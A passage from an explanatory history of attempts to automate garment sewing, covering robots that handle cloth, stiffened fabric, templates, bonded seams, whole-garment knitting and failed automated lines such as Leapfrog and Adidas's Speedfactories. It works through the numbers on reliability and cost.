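Later laboratory robots kept FIGARO's two loops and added more arms. Jin and colleagues review several of them. In 2000, Kudo and colleagues described a two-armed robot that controlled the cloth's tension and matched the sewing machine's speed. Schrimpf and colleagues used several arms with special grippers so each ply could move separately. In 2023, Tokuda and colleagues used two arms and a camera to sew stacked plies along a chosen line without a fixture.

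Jin and colleagues point out that systems with separate grippers usually start with the cloth already in place, so they don't address how to pick it up. Many also treat cloth as a rigid sheet, so they can't handle operations that depend on stretching it.

Their own robot stretches a short piece of fabric to match a longer one as it sews them together, as when attaching an elastic band to a jacket. A person places one end of each piece under the presser foot. The robot winds the other ends onto two suction rollers, each 20 mm in diameter, and the sewing machine then draws the fabric off them. A third roller, next to the presser foot, measures how fast the fabric is moving. This avoids the error that spoiled Gershon's first attempt, in which the computer estimated the fabric's movement from the number of stitches.

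The roller with the longer piece turns at the measured speed. The other one turns more slowly, by a factor of

*ρ* = (*l*ₛ − *u*) / (*l*ₗ − *u*)

where *l*ₛ and *l*ₗ are the lengths of the shorter and longer piece, and *u* is the last 37 mm or so, which the machine sews after the short piece has come off its roller. To match 160 mm of fabric to 200 mm, *ρ* has to be about 0.76, which stretches the short piece by roughly a third.

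At first the stretched fabric kept slipping off during the last turn of the roller. Friction holds a wound-up strip very firmly, but only while enough of it is still wound up. If the tension in the strip is *T*, the friction coefficient is *μ* and the strip touches the roller over an angle *θ* (in radians), the force needed to hold its end is

*F* = *T* e^(−*μθ*)

With a friction coefficient of 1, for example, a full turn reduces the force at the end to about a five-hundredth of the tension, while a quarter turn reduces it only to a fifth, which was more than the suction could hold. Jin and colleagues added a thin roller that presses the fabric down during the last turn. The roller reduced the errors considerably when the short piece had to stretch a lot, but made little difference when the two pieces were close in length.

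In 115 trials with three fabrics, seam ends were misaligned by less than 3 mm on average in every condition, and always by less than 6 mm. The stiffest fabric could not stretch from 150 to 200 mm without a risk of tearing. These alignment results are progress on stretchable cloth, which FIGARO could hardly handle. The rollers probably did better because they hold the cloth across its width, which leaves it less room to buckle than two fingertips do, but they can only feed it in a straight line.

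An error of almost 6 mm could exceed the lower limit of the Japanese tolerance for shirt girth, which is +8 to −5 mm, so Jin and colleagues are too generous in describing their errors as well within the tolerance. And the tolerance is for a finished shirt, in which the errors of several seams can add up.

The robot also seems to have been very slow. When the team checked the speed-measuring roller, the needle made one 2.6 mm stitch per second. At that rate, a 200 mm seam takes 77 seconds, while an operator sewing 3,000 stitches a minute would need about 1.5 seconds.

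### SoftWear Automation

SoftWear Automation, a company in Atlanta, tried to turn camera-guided feeding into a product. It grew out of research at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded its early work. One idea from that research, included in a review by Jin and colleagues, was a new feed-dog mechanism that could steer the cloth as well as move it forward. A camera tracks the cloth, and the machine corrects the cloth's path during sewing. FIGARO used the same principle, but with a robot arm holding the far end of the cloth.

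The company became widely known in 2017, when the Chinese clothing manufacturer Tianyuan Garments planned a T-shirt factory in Arkansas that would use SoftWear's machines, called Sewbots. The projected labour cost was $0.33 a shirt, but the factory did not yet exist, and T-shirts are a difficult product because they are made of knitted fabric.

SoftWear's chief executive has described the trouble that knits caused, and FIGARO's trouble with them suggests one possible reason. FIGARO's cameras followed the edge of the cloth, but the edge of a knit tended to curl up around the presser foot, so the cameras detected an edge in the wrong place and the robot steered towards it. It is unclear whether Sewbots failed in the same way, but any machine that steers by a visible edge has to keep that edge flat.

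In February 2019, SoftWear began renting out its machines. According to Robotics and Automation News (2019), prices started at $5,000 a month per robot, and each robot could add capacity for up to 1 million units a year, depending on the product. At the starting price and full capacity, rent would be 6 cents per unit.

The company also quoted a cost of just over $55 per shift, which assumes three shifts a day, seven days a week. To make a million units a year on that schedule, with eight-hour shifts, a robot would have to finish one about every 32 seconds. A factory that ran the robot at the same pace for one shift on weekdays would make about 237,000 units a year and pay 25 cents in rent for each. It would also have to pay for everything the rent did not cover, including any staff who looked after the machine. SoftWear aimed the offer at basic sewn goods and suggested that factories move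 their sewing workers to premium products.

Softwear Automation raised another $20 million in August 2025, which *The return of the Sewbot!* (Wilson, 2025) called a new start. The lead investor was Bestseller, the Danish fashion company behind Jack & Jones and Vero Moda, and existing investors also took part, according to Texintel's *Softwear Automation's Patented SEWBOT® Technology Secures $20 Million Investment* (2025). Bestseller could use the machines in its own supply chain, so its investment is better evidence of commercial interest than a purely financial investor's would be.

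However, the $0.33 shirt was a projection, the million units were a maximum capacity, and the $20 million was an investment. None of these figures is evidence of how many garments SoftWear has made, and its present output remains unclear. The company describes its system as fully autonomous, but to judge that claim, a buyer would need to know how many saleable garments a Sewbot makes in an ordinary month, in which fabrics, and how often a person has to intervene.

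## Changing the cloth, the seam or the product to suit the machine

FIGARO and the robots that followed it had to handle unmodified cloth. Some engineers have changed the job instead. They stiffen the cloth, clamp it in a frame, glue the panels together, or knit the garment in one piece so that there are no panels to assemble.

### Stiffening the cloth

A plastic that binds the fibres together makes cloth behave more like a solid film, and could make the light shirting described earlier several hundred times as stiff in bending. The load at which a piece buckles rises in proportion. If a 10 cm square of the shirting were 300 times as stiff, it could bear 0.3 N without buckling, about 25 times its weight, so a robot could push it across a table.

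Around 1980, the consultancy Kurt Salmon Associates surveyed sewing technology for the European Economic Community. Its report, *The 1980's*, lists a reversible process for stiffening cloth among the inventions the clothing industry most needed. Earlier attempts had failed because the stiffener went on unevenly, was unpleasant to work with, or was hard to remove. Chemists also had no market for a stiffener until someone built machines to handle stiff panels, and machine builders had no reason to build them without a stiffener.

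Jonathan Zornow, the founder of the American company Sewbo, got round this by using existing machines. His robot sewed a T-shirt in 2016 with an ordinary industrial arm and a consumer sewing machine, according to Hackster's *Watch a Robot Sew a T-Shirt*. He stiffened the fabric with polyvinyl alcohol (Catwell, 2016, *This robot can automatically sew you a t-shirt*), a plastic that dissolves in water, so washing the finished garment makes it soft again. Zornow explains in ASME's *AI and Thermoplastics Helps Robots Sew* that he made "the fabric as simple as sheet metal" instead of making the robot as complicated as fabric.

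The plastic also softens when heated, so a machine can mould a panel into a tube for a sleeve, or weld two panels together at a few points to keep them from shifting during sewing. A plain suction gripper can carry a stiffened panel, probably because the plastic closes pores that would otherwise leak air.

The ARM Institute, a Pittsburgh robotics consortium supported by the US Department of Defense, funded much of the later development. In the first project, completed in 2020, Sewbo worked with Siemens, the University of California, Berkeley, and Bluewater Defense, a maker of military uniforms. Their robot sewed pocket flaps for military trousers. The flaps met Bluewater's quality requirements, but the robot was slower than a human operator, according to ARM Institute's *Robotic Assembly of Garments*. In February 2022, a team demonstrated the method on denim trousers at a Levi Strauss research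 centre (ARM Institute, *Project Highlight*, 2022).

The move to denim had an economic reason. In Inquirer News' *Robots set sights on new job* (2022), Eric Spackey, Bluewater's chief executive, objected that stiffening "just adds another process" and so raises costs. He accepted that it might make sense for firms that wash their garments anyway, as jeans makers do.

### How well the stiffened cloth sewed

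*Robotic Automation in Apparel Manufacturing* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Siemens and its partners built. An overhead camera finds a stiffened panel by comparing its outline with the cutting machine's digital drawing. The robot carries the panels to an ultrasonic welder, which tacks them together, and then takes the joined piece to a conventional sewing machine. A second camera tracks the edge at the needle, and the robot corrects its path whenever the seam strays beyond a set tolerance.

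The team sewed straight and curved seams on trouser panels, ten times under each of four conditions. In half the runs, they weakened the gripper's suction to make the cloth slip. They then measured the distance from stitch to edge every 10 mm with a caliper. The table shows the average error.

| How the robot steered | Normal suction | Weakened suction |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed path, no feedback | 1.4 mm | 9.8 mm |
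| Correction by camera | 1.6 mm | 3.1 mm |

When the grip held the cloth firmly, the camera made the seam slightly worse because its edge detection was noisy. When the cloth slipped, the camera cut the error by two-thirds, but the error still just missed the industry standard of less than 3 mm. Since these errors are averages, parts of the seams must have been further off.

FIGARO was more accurate than this on untreated cloth in 1987, with a largest error of 0.91 mm in its sample run, though its own cameras measured that error. Stiffening therefore doesn't seem to have made the seam more accurate. It helped with the steps before the seam, because the robot could pick up a panel, carry it and join it to another without special fingers or a tension sensor.

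Siemens and its partners then took the system into a factory that makes denim shorts. *A Deployment Case Study in Robotic Apparel Automation* (Narayanan, Ajith and colleagues, 2026) reports two sets of trials, both run on a line parallel to the main one to avoid disrupting production.

| | Back pockets | Seams that shape the shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Work in one trial | Hem and attach the pocket, sew its decorative arc, place the tag | Sew the front, side and back seams |
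| Share of all operations | 26% | 6% |
| Trials | 70 | 50 |
| Success | 90% | 90% |
| Average time | 180 seconds | 360 seconds |

At these speeds, the robot would complete about 18 good pocket assemblies an hour, or 9 good sets of seams, and someone would have to find and repair the defective tenth. The times don't include stiffening the cloth. Narayanan and colleagues give no time for an operator doing the same work, so the robot's relative speed is unknown. They also accepted seams up to a quarter of an inch (6.4 mm) out of place, about twice the 3 mm that the team's earlier paper had called the accepted limit.

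The pocket trials covered more of the operations but did less that was new. Around 1980, Kurt Salmon Associates had already found machines that took jeans pockets from a stack, hemmed and decorated them, and restacked them. The Siemens cell used existing machines to hem and attach pockets, and much of the robot's job was to load those machines. Automating the three shaping seams was harder, because the shorts stop being flat as those seams close.

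In the first deployment, humidity affected the water-soluble stiffener, and panels from a single production lot curled by different amounts. The robot sewed along a fixed path, as it had in the laboratory, and could not adjust. For the second deployment, the team added cameras and closed-loop control. The stiffener spared engineers from having to model the fabric, as intended, but they still had to measure each panel.

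Siemens and Sewbo give a higher estimate of how much of the work they can automate. In an April 2026 interview, ARM Institute's *Project Highlight* (2026), they say they have demonstrated the processes for half of the labour in a pair of jeans. This could be consistent with the 32% of operations in the factory study if those operations take longer than average. They also say that more than 50% of assembly operations are now open to automation. That is harder to reconcile with the 32%, and the factory trials do not support it.

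The method has not yet reached regular production. In 2022, the owner of a small jeans factory in Los Angeles was preparing to install an experimental machine. In April 2026, Sewbo was making plans with a partner factory in the same city and starting to raise money for a full assembly line.

### Clamping the cloth in a template

A template sewing machine keeps cloth in place without chemicals. An operator closes the panels inside a flat frame, typically two hinged plastic sheets with a slot where the seam will run, and the machine moves the frame under the needle along a programmed path. The framed cloth behaves like a rigid part, so the machine doesn't need to find the edge, measure tension or react to slipping. It can sew a tight curve or a corner as easily as a straight line.

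The principle was in use by 1980. Kurt Salmon Associates described collar machines that moved a clamp under a fixed needle, or a needle over a fixed clamp, and machines that sewed jacket flaps in a jig. Jigs for larger parts were more common for women's coats than for menswear, because menswear designs varied too much, especially in length.

Templates work with a wide range of fabrics but limit the machine to particular shapes. The seam path is software, so an operator can load a new one in seconds, but a factory generally needs a different physical frame for each operation and size. A style with six template operations in five sizes could need 30 frames, which the factory has to design, cut, store and retrieve.

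The effect on changeover depends on the size of the order. If changeover takes a time *S* and the machine then sews *N* pieces at *t* each, the share of time lost is

*S* / (*S* + *N* · *t*)

Suppose changeover takes 20 minutes and each piece takes 30 seconds. Changeover then takes up about 4% of the machine's time on an order of 1,000 pieces, and about 44% on an order of 50. A short run also spreads the cost of the frames over fewer garments.

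This helps explain why machine makers told Kurt Salmon Associates that lack of flexibility was the biggest obstacle to selling automatic equipment. Some were trying to make their machines more flexible by using guide rails that a factory could bend to a new shape. Jigs suit products that change less often than clothes. Ajith and colleagues mention a sewing robot from the Japanese company Yaskawa that uses jigs to make seat covers.

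A template also leaves the hardest handling to the operator, who separates the plies and lines them up in the frame. But the operator can load one frame while the machine sews another, and the seam no longer depends on the operator's sewing skill. Recent Chinese installations, described in a later section, use robots to load the machines.

### Gluing and welding the seams

A lockstitch needs a needle above the cloth and a hook below it, so either the cloth has to travel through the machine or the needle and hook have to move together. Glue needs access from only one side, so a panel can lie on a flat bed while a nozzle applies adhesive along its edge, and then a second panel is laid on top. Gluing also eliminates trimming thread and refilling bobbins, and there is no feed dog to drag one ply ahead of the other.

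Welding has similar advantages but works only on materials that melt. Around 1980, according to Kurt Salmon Associates, manufacturers used heat welding almost entirely for plastic-film garments, and ultrasonic welding for films and fabrics with a lot of synthetic fibre. Adhesives were more widely used, because they fixed the stiff inner layer to the outer fabric in collars and similar parts. Developers had shown they could make a whole garment with adhesives and no thread, but nobody had adopted the method commercially. The consultants expected sewing to remain the main method because sewn seams are soft, strong and stretchy, and a tailor can undo them to alter the garment.

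CreateMe, a company in Newark, California, is trying to commercialise fully bonded garments. Its robots assemble the panels, and its adhesive forms a seam less than a millimetre wide. In the BBC News article *Robo-top* (May 2026), chief executive Cam Myers says that the process works with cotton, wool and leather, and that the adhesive sets permanently, so washing and ironing won't melt it. If that holds up over a garment's life, it removes the main material limit on welding. The company concedes in Textile World's *Redefining How Clothes Are Made* (2025) that stitching may still be better for some niche uses and highly textured materials.

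CreateMe launched its system in September 2025 with women's underwear as the first product (Textile World, *CreateMe Launches Robotic Apparel Manufacturing Platform And First Commercial-Grade Garments*, 2025). The company says its T-shirt system fits into 1,200 square feet (about 110 square metres) and works 20 times faster than manual sewing (Specialty Fabrics Review, 2026).

CreateMe's announced plans are modest. The shirt brand UNTUCKit expected to produce some 50,000 bonded T-shirts a year with CreateMe from autumn 2026, or about 960 a week, according to Inside Denim's *Partnership to advance automation in apparel making* (2026). Demand, reliability or caution with a new product may be limiting the volume. Borneman (2026) reported in *Textile World* that in September 2026 CreateMe was still expanding its management to speed up commercialisation. It is unclear how many garments CreateMe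 now makes.

Bonding changes only the last step. A machine still has to take a panel off the stack and place it on another one. It also has less chance to correct a mistake, because glued panels meet all at once, while an operator at a sewing machine can keep adjusting the edges as the seam runs. CreateMe keeps this manageable by choosing underwear and T-shirts, which have few parts and change little in construction between seasons. Myers calls variety a key challenge and says that a company won't get far by making only white T-shirts.

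### Knitting the garment whole

A knitting machine can avoid almost all assembly. To make a pullover, it knits the body and the two sleeves as three separate tubes, then joins them at the armholes and continues up to the neck. The machine holds the yarn and the growing fabric on its needles throughout, so it never has to pick up a loose panel.

By 1980, knitted gloves and tights needed little or no sewing, and Kurt Salmon Associates also listed girdles, sweaters and dresses. Shima Seiki, a Japanese company that started with glove machines, extended the idea in the 1990s with its WholeGarment system. *Japan's apparel industry in hi-tech bid to secure future* (Kannampilly, 2016) reports that about a dozen brands signed up in the first year and that some 800 companies, nearly half of them Japanese, were using the system by 2016. Of the four approaches, this is the clearest case of a machine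 making finished garments in ordinary commercial production.

One worker can run ten of these machines, and each takes about half an hour to knit a sample pullover. If regular production runs at the same speed, a pullover needs only three minutes of a worker's time, but making a million a year would take 57 machines running day and night. SoftWear advertised a capacity of up to a million simpler items a year for a single Sewbot. Whole-garment knitting therefore saves labour and yarn but needs a lot of machinery, which is easier to justify for an expensive sweater than for a cheap T-shirt. It also can't make garments of woven cloth, such as jeans, dress shirts and suits.

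Other processes skip the yarn too. Manufacturers once made PVC garments by dipping a heated form in powder, but gave up because the moulds were expensive and the output was low. A robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recently made a custom-fitted plastic glove in 15 minutes, according to *MIT robot weaves strange clothes like a spider—from plastic* (DeGeurin, 2026). The prototype's speed would again be a problem in mass production, though perhaps not for medical or protective gloves that have to fit one person exactly.

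### Are narrow methods a weakness?

All four approaches work by sacrificing flexibility. Stiffening suits garments that go through a wash, templates suit long runs of the same shape, bonding has started with simple garments, and whole-garment knitting makes only knitwear. A sceptic could conclude that engineers have automated special cases but not ordinary sewing.

Most industrial automation began by changing the work to suit the machine. Car factories bring each part to the robot in a fixture, and designers change parts to make them easier to assemble. The textile industry did the same with looms and cutting tables, and people don't consider these failures for not reproducing what a weaver or a cutter did by hand. A narrow method can also matter a great deal if the product is as common as jeans.

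That reply is right about the principle, but it leaves out the problems a restriction causes when the product changes. The vacuum on a cutting table works with almost any fabric and any pattern, and it releases the cloth when someone turns off the pump. Templates accept many fabrics but need new frames for a new shape. Sewbo's process takes a new shape directly from a digital drawing, but every garment has to stay stiffened through production and then be washed to remove the stiffener. Neither templates nor Sewbo's process yet gives sewing rooms a cheap, temporary hold that doesn't limit what the factory can make, as the vacuum does for cutting rooms.

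The niches have grown slowly. The stiffening projects went from sewing pocket flaps in 2020 to sewing the shaping seams of a pair of shorts by 2026, and whole-garment knitting spread from gloves to pullovers. But growth in one niche does little for the others. A better stiffener could let robots sew more of a pair of jeans, but it wouldn't help with a wool jacket that can't go through hot water.

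## Joining stations into an automatic factory

Most of the machines described so far do one operation and then stop until someone brings more cloth. From about 1980, governments and clothing firms in the United States, Japan and Europe paid for large programmes to join such machines into lines that would turn cut panels into sewn garments. The programmes produced working machines, but factories mostly adopted individual devices rather than whole lines.

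### Why a line is harder than its stations

Suppose a garment goes through *n* handling steps and each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the garment gets through without help is *p*ⁿ. The table shows this chance for 20 steps. The last column assumes that someone fixes each failure and sends the garment on.

| Success per step | Garments that need no help | Interventions per 100 garments |
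|---|---|---|
| 97% | 54% | 60 |
| 99% | 82% | 20 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 2 |

On a 20-station line that finishes a garment every minute, somebody would have to step in 36 times an hour if each station succeeded 97% of the time, but only about once every 50 minutes if each succeeded 99.9% of the time. In the denim-shorts trials by Siemens and its partners, the robot succeeded 90% of the time at each of two jobs that together made up about a third of the operations. If the other operations failed at the same average rate, about half of the shorts would get through without anyone stepping in.

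Real failures are not independent. One bad roll of cloth can cause many failures in the same few garments, which leaves more garments without any failure than the table predicts.

A second attempt helps far more. If a machine detected every failure and could retry once with the same odds, it would succeed 99.91% of the time instead of 97%, and the line's success rate would rise from 54% to 98%. Operators retry all day when they drop a ply or misalign an edge, and nobody records it as a failure. But a machine can retry only if it detects the failure and the cloth is still in a usable state, which for a crooked seam means unpicking it first.

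Stoppages add up too. If a station runs for a time *m* between stoppages and takes a time *r* to restart, a line of *n* such stations with nothing stored between them runs for a share of the time equal to

1 / (1 + *n* · *r*/*m*)

If a station runs for an hour between stoppages and takes three minutes to restart, it runs 95% of the time, but a line of ten such stations that halts whenever one stops runs only 67% of the time. In an ordinary sewing room, the bundles waiting at each station let the others keep working when one stops. An automatic line could also keep stacks of parts between its machines, but then each machine would have to separate the plies again.

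Parts also get harder to handle as they move down the line. A camera can see all of a flat panel, but once the side and shoulder seams close, some layers are hidden behind others. Hanifin (1990), in *Automated Garment Handling for Pressing*, describes the difficulty of one late step, laying trousers on a press. The trousers arrive in a heap or on a hanger, so their position is unknown. The seams of each leg must lie on top of each other to within a quarter of an inch (6 mm), but they are hard to find because tailors hide them by matching the fabric. The operator then smooths the cloth with a complicated series of movements, feeling and looking in between. Hanifin's team at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute had only just started work on the problem.

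A change of style can stop the whole line if there are no stores of work between stations, whereas in a room that works with bundles, a technician can reset one station while the others keep sewing. If one technician resets ten stations in turn at 20 minutes each, the line stops for 200 minutes. An order of 1,000 pieces at 30 seconds each takes 500 minutes to sew, so changeover takes up 29% of the total time, compared with 4% for a single station. The new style may also need different operations in a different order, which is harder to arrange on a fixed line with only one route than in a room where a person can carry a bundle to any machine.

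### The American sleeve machine

In 1979, a group of American firms and the US government set up the Textile/Clothing Technology Corporation, known as (TC)². It first sponsored a study, which found that fabric handling most urgently needed automating. According to Gershon, the corporation then chose to automate the sleeve of a man's suit coat rather than do general research. The Office of Technology Assessment put production of these sleeves at 20 million a year. Draper Laboratory, an engineering laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, began the work in 1981, and by 1986 funding had grown to $7.7 million a year.

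Draper completed a prototype in 1985. An automatic loader delivered the panels to a viewing table, where an overhead camera located them. A robot with a gripper made of three jointed sections picked up a single ply, folded it and aligned its edges. A transfer door then moved the folded part to the sewing unit.

The engineers considered holding the cloth under a large foam-backed presser foot while the machine sewed it, but each garment size would have needed its own foot, so they chose foam-backed belts instead. One set of belts pressed on the cloth in front of the sewing head and another behind it, covering most of the surface, so that the limp panel moved like a rigid object. The two sets interlocked in a way that left the head free to move sideways. The head sewed a curved seam by moving across the cloth as the belts carried it forward. More belts underneath could move the lower ply at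 a different speed from the upper one, which worked a little extra length into one side of the seam.

The computer planned the head's movements from a video image taken before the cloth entered the sewing unit. No sensor tracked the cloth after that, so if it slipped, the head kept following a path that no longer matched the cloth's edge.

If the cloth lags behind the belts by a distance *d*, the seam ends up *d* sin *α* too close to the edge or too far from it, where *α* is the angle between the edge and the direction of travel. The lag doesn't change the width of the seam on a straight edge parallel to the belts, but a 5 mm lag moves the seam by 1.7 mm where the edge runs at 20° and by 3.5 mm at 45°. Gershon expected buckling to be worse on intricate curves too, because the sideways movement of the head would shear the cloth between the belts.

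He was arguing for a rival design and drew on his experience with FIGARO, so his criticism is not a test of Draper's machine. The design did lack feedback, but that looks fixable. The head could already move sideways, so a camera next to the needle could in principle have corrected its position during sewing. The more serious limit was that the robot only handled the cloth and the sewing unit only sewed it, while some jobs, such as turning a panel around the needle to start on the next side, need both at once.

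In 1985, Draper passed the technology to Singer. The prototype had one handling module and one sewing module, and parts went back and forth between them, which made it slow. Singer decided to build a line with several modules of each kind so that work would flow in one direction. In April 1987, the Office of Technology Assessment reported that (TC)² had automated the sleeve and that Singer planned to begin commercial use late that year.

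Singer's engineers still had to automate most of what an operator does. Gershon reproduces a list, from an account of the company's approach, of the breakthroughs that flexible garment assembly would need. It includes reliable grippers for picking up and carrying cloth, accurate stacking, sensors for positioning, and robots that could sew intricate curves and pivot smoothly with the needle down.

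It is unclear whether Singer ever sold a sleeve line, or when and why it gave up. Just Style's *TC2 leading the way in changing times*, a retrospective on TC2's first two decades, mentions several machines the corporation developed with Draper but not the sleeve machine. The omission would be odd if the sleeve machine had been a commercial success.

The article does explain what happened to a later, more ambitious machine. It was nearly a small automatic factory, cutting out fleece jogging trousers and sewing everything except the waistband, and it cost $250,000. Several large firms had asked for this kind of automation, but by the time the machine was on sale, many of them were moving production to low-wage countries and could no longer justify the cost. The same shift in production also affected a machine that set sleeves into T-shirts, a job that about 4,000 American operators did often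 and that was causing them physical problems.

This account relies on the corporation's own staff, who had an obvious reason to blame the market, and it gives no speeds or failure rates. But jogging trousers do seem a good choice for an automated line, because they have few parts, a loose fit, and a style that changes little. The machine may well have worked but arrived too late.

### Japan's blazer plant

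Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) aimed for a complete factory from the start. In 1982, it launched the Automated Sewing System, planned to last eight years and cost ¥13 billion. Three government laboratories did the basic research and 28 companies developed the machines. *Activités de R. et D. au Japon* (1986), from Canada's Department of Regional Industrial Expansion, reports that the project had about 600 researchers, and that in March 1986 it was extended by a year and its total budget was cut to ¥10 billion. That averages about ¥1.1 billion a year over nine years, or about $6.5 million at 1986 exchange rates, slightly less than (TC)² was getting each year by then.

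The project aimed to cut production time by at least half, make many styles in small quantities, and suit small and medium-sized firms. The last aim was in doubt early on. Officials of the companies' research association told the Canadian visitor that probably only large firms could use the whole system, while smaller ones would buy or rent the parts they needed most and could afford.

The engineers planned to avoid three-dimensional handling for as long as possible. Machines would first sew small flat parts such as collars and cuffs. Then a robot would place the temporarily stiffened pieces on a dummy, and a second robot arm would carry a small sewing head around them. One government laboratory built an arm for this with seven joints, one more than it needed, so that its elbow could move clear of obstacles. Another built a gripper that copied a thumb and index finger and measured thickness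 to pick up only the top ply.

Even replacing an empty bobbin, which an operator does without much thought, had to be automated, because a line with no operators would otherwise stop when the thread ran out. Aisin Seiki, a Toyota group company, built a sewing machine whose arm tilted up by 30° so that an automatic changer could replace the bobbin. In 1985, its engineers were still working on how to repair a broken thread. Meanwhile, the company was selling the Toyota Sewing System, in which people did the handling.

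In the 1990 financial year, the project ran a pilot plant in the science city of Tsukuba that made a women's blazer. The plant had four sections, for laser cutting, sewing parts, assembly and pressing. Takagi, Uto and other engineers at Hitachi, which supplied the cameras and the control system, describe how it worked in *Application of Image Recognition and Process Flow Technologies to Automated Sewing Systems* (1991).

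Each cut panel was marked with a five-digit number that was invisible in ordinary light. A camera read the number under ultraviolet light at the entrance to the parts section, and the control computer sent the panel's identity to the machines ahead so they could select the right jig and sewing sequence. When one machine finished, the computer started the next. The computer also had jigs prepared in advance to reduce changeover time. Stores of cut panels, sewn parts and half-finished garments separated the sections, so each could run alone if another stopped.

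The plant also remeasured the cloth during assembly. Panels stretch or shrink with temperature, humidity and handling, so a camera checked the position of the blazer front just before a robot placed the pocket on it. The robot aligned invisible marks on plain cloth and matched the pattern on patterned cloth. After another machine had sewn the pocket on, two cameras inspected it. Light from below, through a translucent conveyor belt, showed the outline of the panel, and the pocket's shadow showed its position. Draper's sewing unit had no such checks. They are a sensible way to deal with multiplying errors, although someone still has to unpick any crooked pocket they find.

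Takagi and colleagues report that most of the machines in the parts section ran together without anyone passing work between them, which they considered a world first. NEDO, the government agency for industrial technology, states in its *Achievement report for fiscal 1990 on the research and development* (1991) that all the equipment in that section met its targets. The agency took this as a sign that an unmanned clothing plant was feasible.

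Both statements are about the parts section, which prepared the fronts and backs of the blazer while they were still fairly flat. The assembly section had the harder job. *Report on achievements of research and development of an automatic sewing system* (1989) lists the operations that the companies' research association was automating there. They included the left side seam and the centre back seam early in the sequence, and attaching the sleeves at the end. In between came the back collar, the shoulder seams and the front collar, all of which the association called difficult to automate. Unless the engineers solved all three in the next two years, people would have to do some of the sewing in the middle of the line.

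Takagi and colleagues also do not say how many blazers the plant made or how often staff had to step in. Without those figures, it is hard to translate the claim that the machines met their targets into a success rate per garment.

Lack of money doesn't seem to have ended the project, which ran a year longer than planned. Its goal was to prove the technology in an experiment, not to sell it. The government owned the results and intended to license them to any capable firm, Japanese or foreign. None of the participants had asked for a licence when the Canadian official visited, but that was five years before the project ended, so it is weak evidence about the final demand. Hitachi did bring one device to market quickly, by 1991. It was the camera system that located the pattern on the cloth before cutting.

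### Europe: BRITE and Leapfrog

The European Commission spread its money more widely. In 1985, it launched BRITE, an industrial technology programme that covered products made from flexible materials. Gershon reports that the 13 projects approved for the first three years dealt with every stage of clothing production. The projects were "pre-competitive", meaning that rival firms could share the research before anyone developed a product from it. The programme therefore can't be judged as a single factory that succeeded or failed.

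Elsewhere in Europe, the universities of Hull and Durham each developed a line that partly assembled underwear. In Sweden, an engineer named Nilsson drew up a design for a factory in which automatic and manual stations would share one computer system. He accepted that people would have to assemble complex three-dimensional parts for the foreseeable future.

Leapfrog, the largest European attempt at a full line, set out to remove them. It brought together 35 companies and research institutes from 11 countries, including the fashion house Hugo Boss, and cost €23 million, partly funded by the European Commission. New Scientist's *Rag-trade robots* (2011) describes the project's goal as a line of robots that could make a suit jacket. The organisers chose a jacket because it is difficult to make, and they reasoned that if robots could make one, almost any other garment would be easy.

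The engineers first thought of stiffening the fabric with a spray that would wash out later, but shelved the idea because of the extra cost and the risk of changing how the cloth felt. They then settled on a dummy, much like the Japanese project's. It had a flexible metal mesh for skin and a segmented spine, and hydraulic pistons changed its size and shape to fit a particular customer. Suction grippers took the cut pieces from the table, and an overhead rail carried them to the dummy. Pins through the mesh held the cloth while a robot arm with a sewing head stitched along the joins.

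The sewing arm took 20 seconds to do a job that would take an experienced worker five minutes, making it fifteen times faster. But this comparison covers only the work done after the cloth is in place.

When the team tested the whole line, more than five years after starting, it produced a jacket with no sleeves, pockets, buttons or lining, and a person had to watch for folds and wrinkles during sewing. The coordinator, Lutz Walter, said that sleeves would pose no extra problem and that machines for sewing on buttons already existed. He was right about the buttons, but his claim about sleeves is hard to accept, since (TC)² had spent years on making the sleeve alone, and attaching one means easing a longer edge into a shorter one around a tight curve.

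Walter also pointed out that car factories still use people for quality control. But those inspectors check the output of many reliable robots. If a person has to be beside each jacket while a machine sews it, the line has changed the worker's job but hasn't eliminated it.

### Adidas's Speedfactories

Adidas tried making running shoes close to its customers in two highly automated plants, called Speedfactories. It started them up between 2016 and 2018, in Ansbach, Germany, and near Atlanta. Their combined planned capacity was about a million pairs a year, while the company's suppliers made roughly 400 million. In November 2019, Adidas announced that it would stop production at both by April 2020 and use the technology at two suppliers in Asia instead. It said this would make better use of existing capacity and give it more freedom in designing products.

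Unlike Leapfrog's jacket line, the plants made products that people could buy. But they were a weaker test of cloth handling, because many of the shoes had knitted uppers, which leave fewer loose pieces to join. Adidas's wish for more design freedom suggests that the plants had trouble making varied designs, as expected from the long changeover times of a linked line. However, a company closing a widely publicised factory will choose carefully which reasons to give, and the announcement doesn't show how much this problem mattered compared with the cost of running two small plants far from the rest of Adidas's supply chain.

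### What factories kept

| Programme | What went into use | What did not become a lasting production line |
|---|---|---|
| (TC)² | Machines that cut one ply at a time, which it helped Gerber and another firm develop in the early 1990s | The suit-sleeve line and the jogging-trouser machine |
| Automated Sewing System | Hitachi's camera system for matching patterns before cutting | The blazer plant |
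| Leapfrog | A system for comparing fabric colours at Hugo Boss, and stitching and laser welding for air bags and life jackets | The jacket line |
| Adidas | Production methods transferred to suppliers in Asia | The two Speedfactories |

Three of the devices in the middle column work on cloth before assembly, a stage where machines were already doing well. Air bags and life jackets do need assembly, but a manufacturer can make the same design for years, and how the fabric drapes doesn't matter. The clothing programmes could not pass on the automatic route from loose panels to a finished garment that they had been set up to create.

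These projects ended for different reasons. The jogging-trouser machine lost its buyers. The Japanese project ended on its revised schedule; its parts section worked, but assembly was doubtful. The technology for Leapfrog's line was unfinished. It is unclear from the evidence why work on the sleeve machine ended.

The technical and cost explanations overlap, though, because a line's failure rate determines how many people have to stay. If a line has 20 steps that each succeed 97% of the time and makes a garment a minute, it needs help about every 100 seconds, which is a full-time job. At 99.9%, one person could look after several lines. A higher success rate could therefore make an unprofitable line profitable, even if wages and equipment prices stayed the same.

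## Robots that learn to handle cloth, in laboratories and in factories

Robots have become much more reliable at handling cloth since about 2022, mainly because engineers now record people doing the job and fit a neural network to the recordings, instead of writing the control rules themselves. The best of these robots can fold laundry for hours with few mistakes. In 2026, learning robots began loading sewing machines in Chinese clothing factories.

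### How a learned policy works

In robotics, a policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. Gershon's sewing robot, FIGARO, had a policy of two short formulas with four constants that he tuned by hand. A learned policy takes in whole camera images and has millions or billions of constants, which a computer sets from examples.

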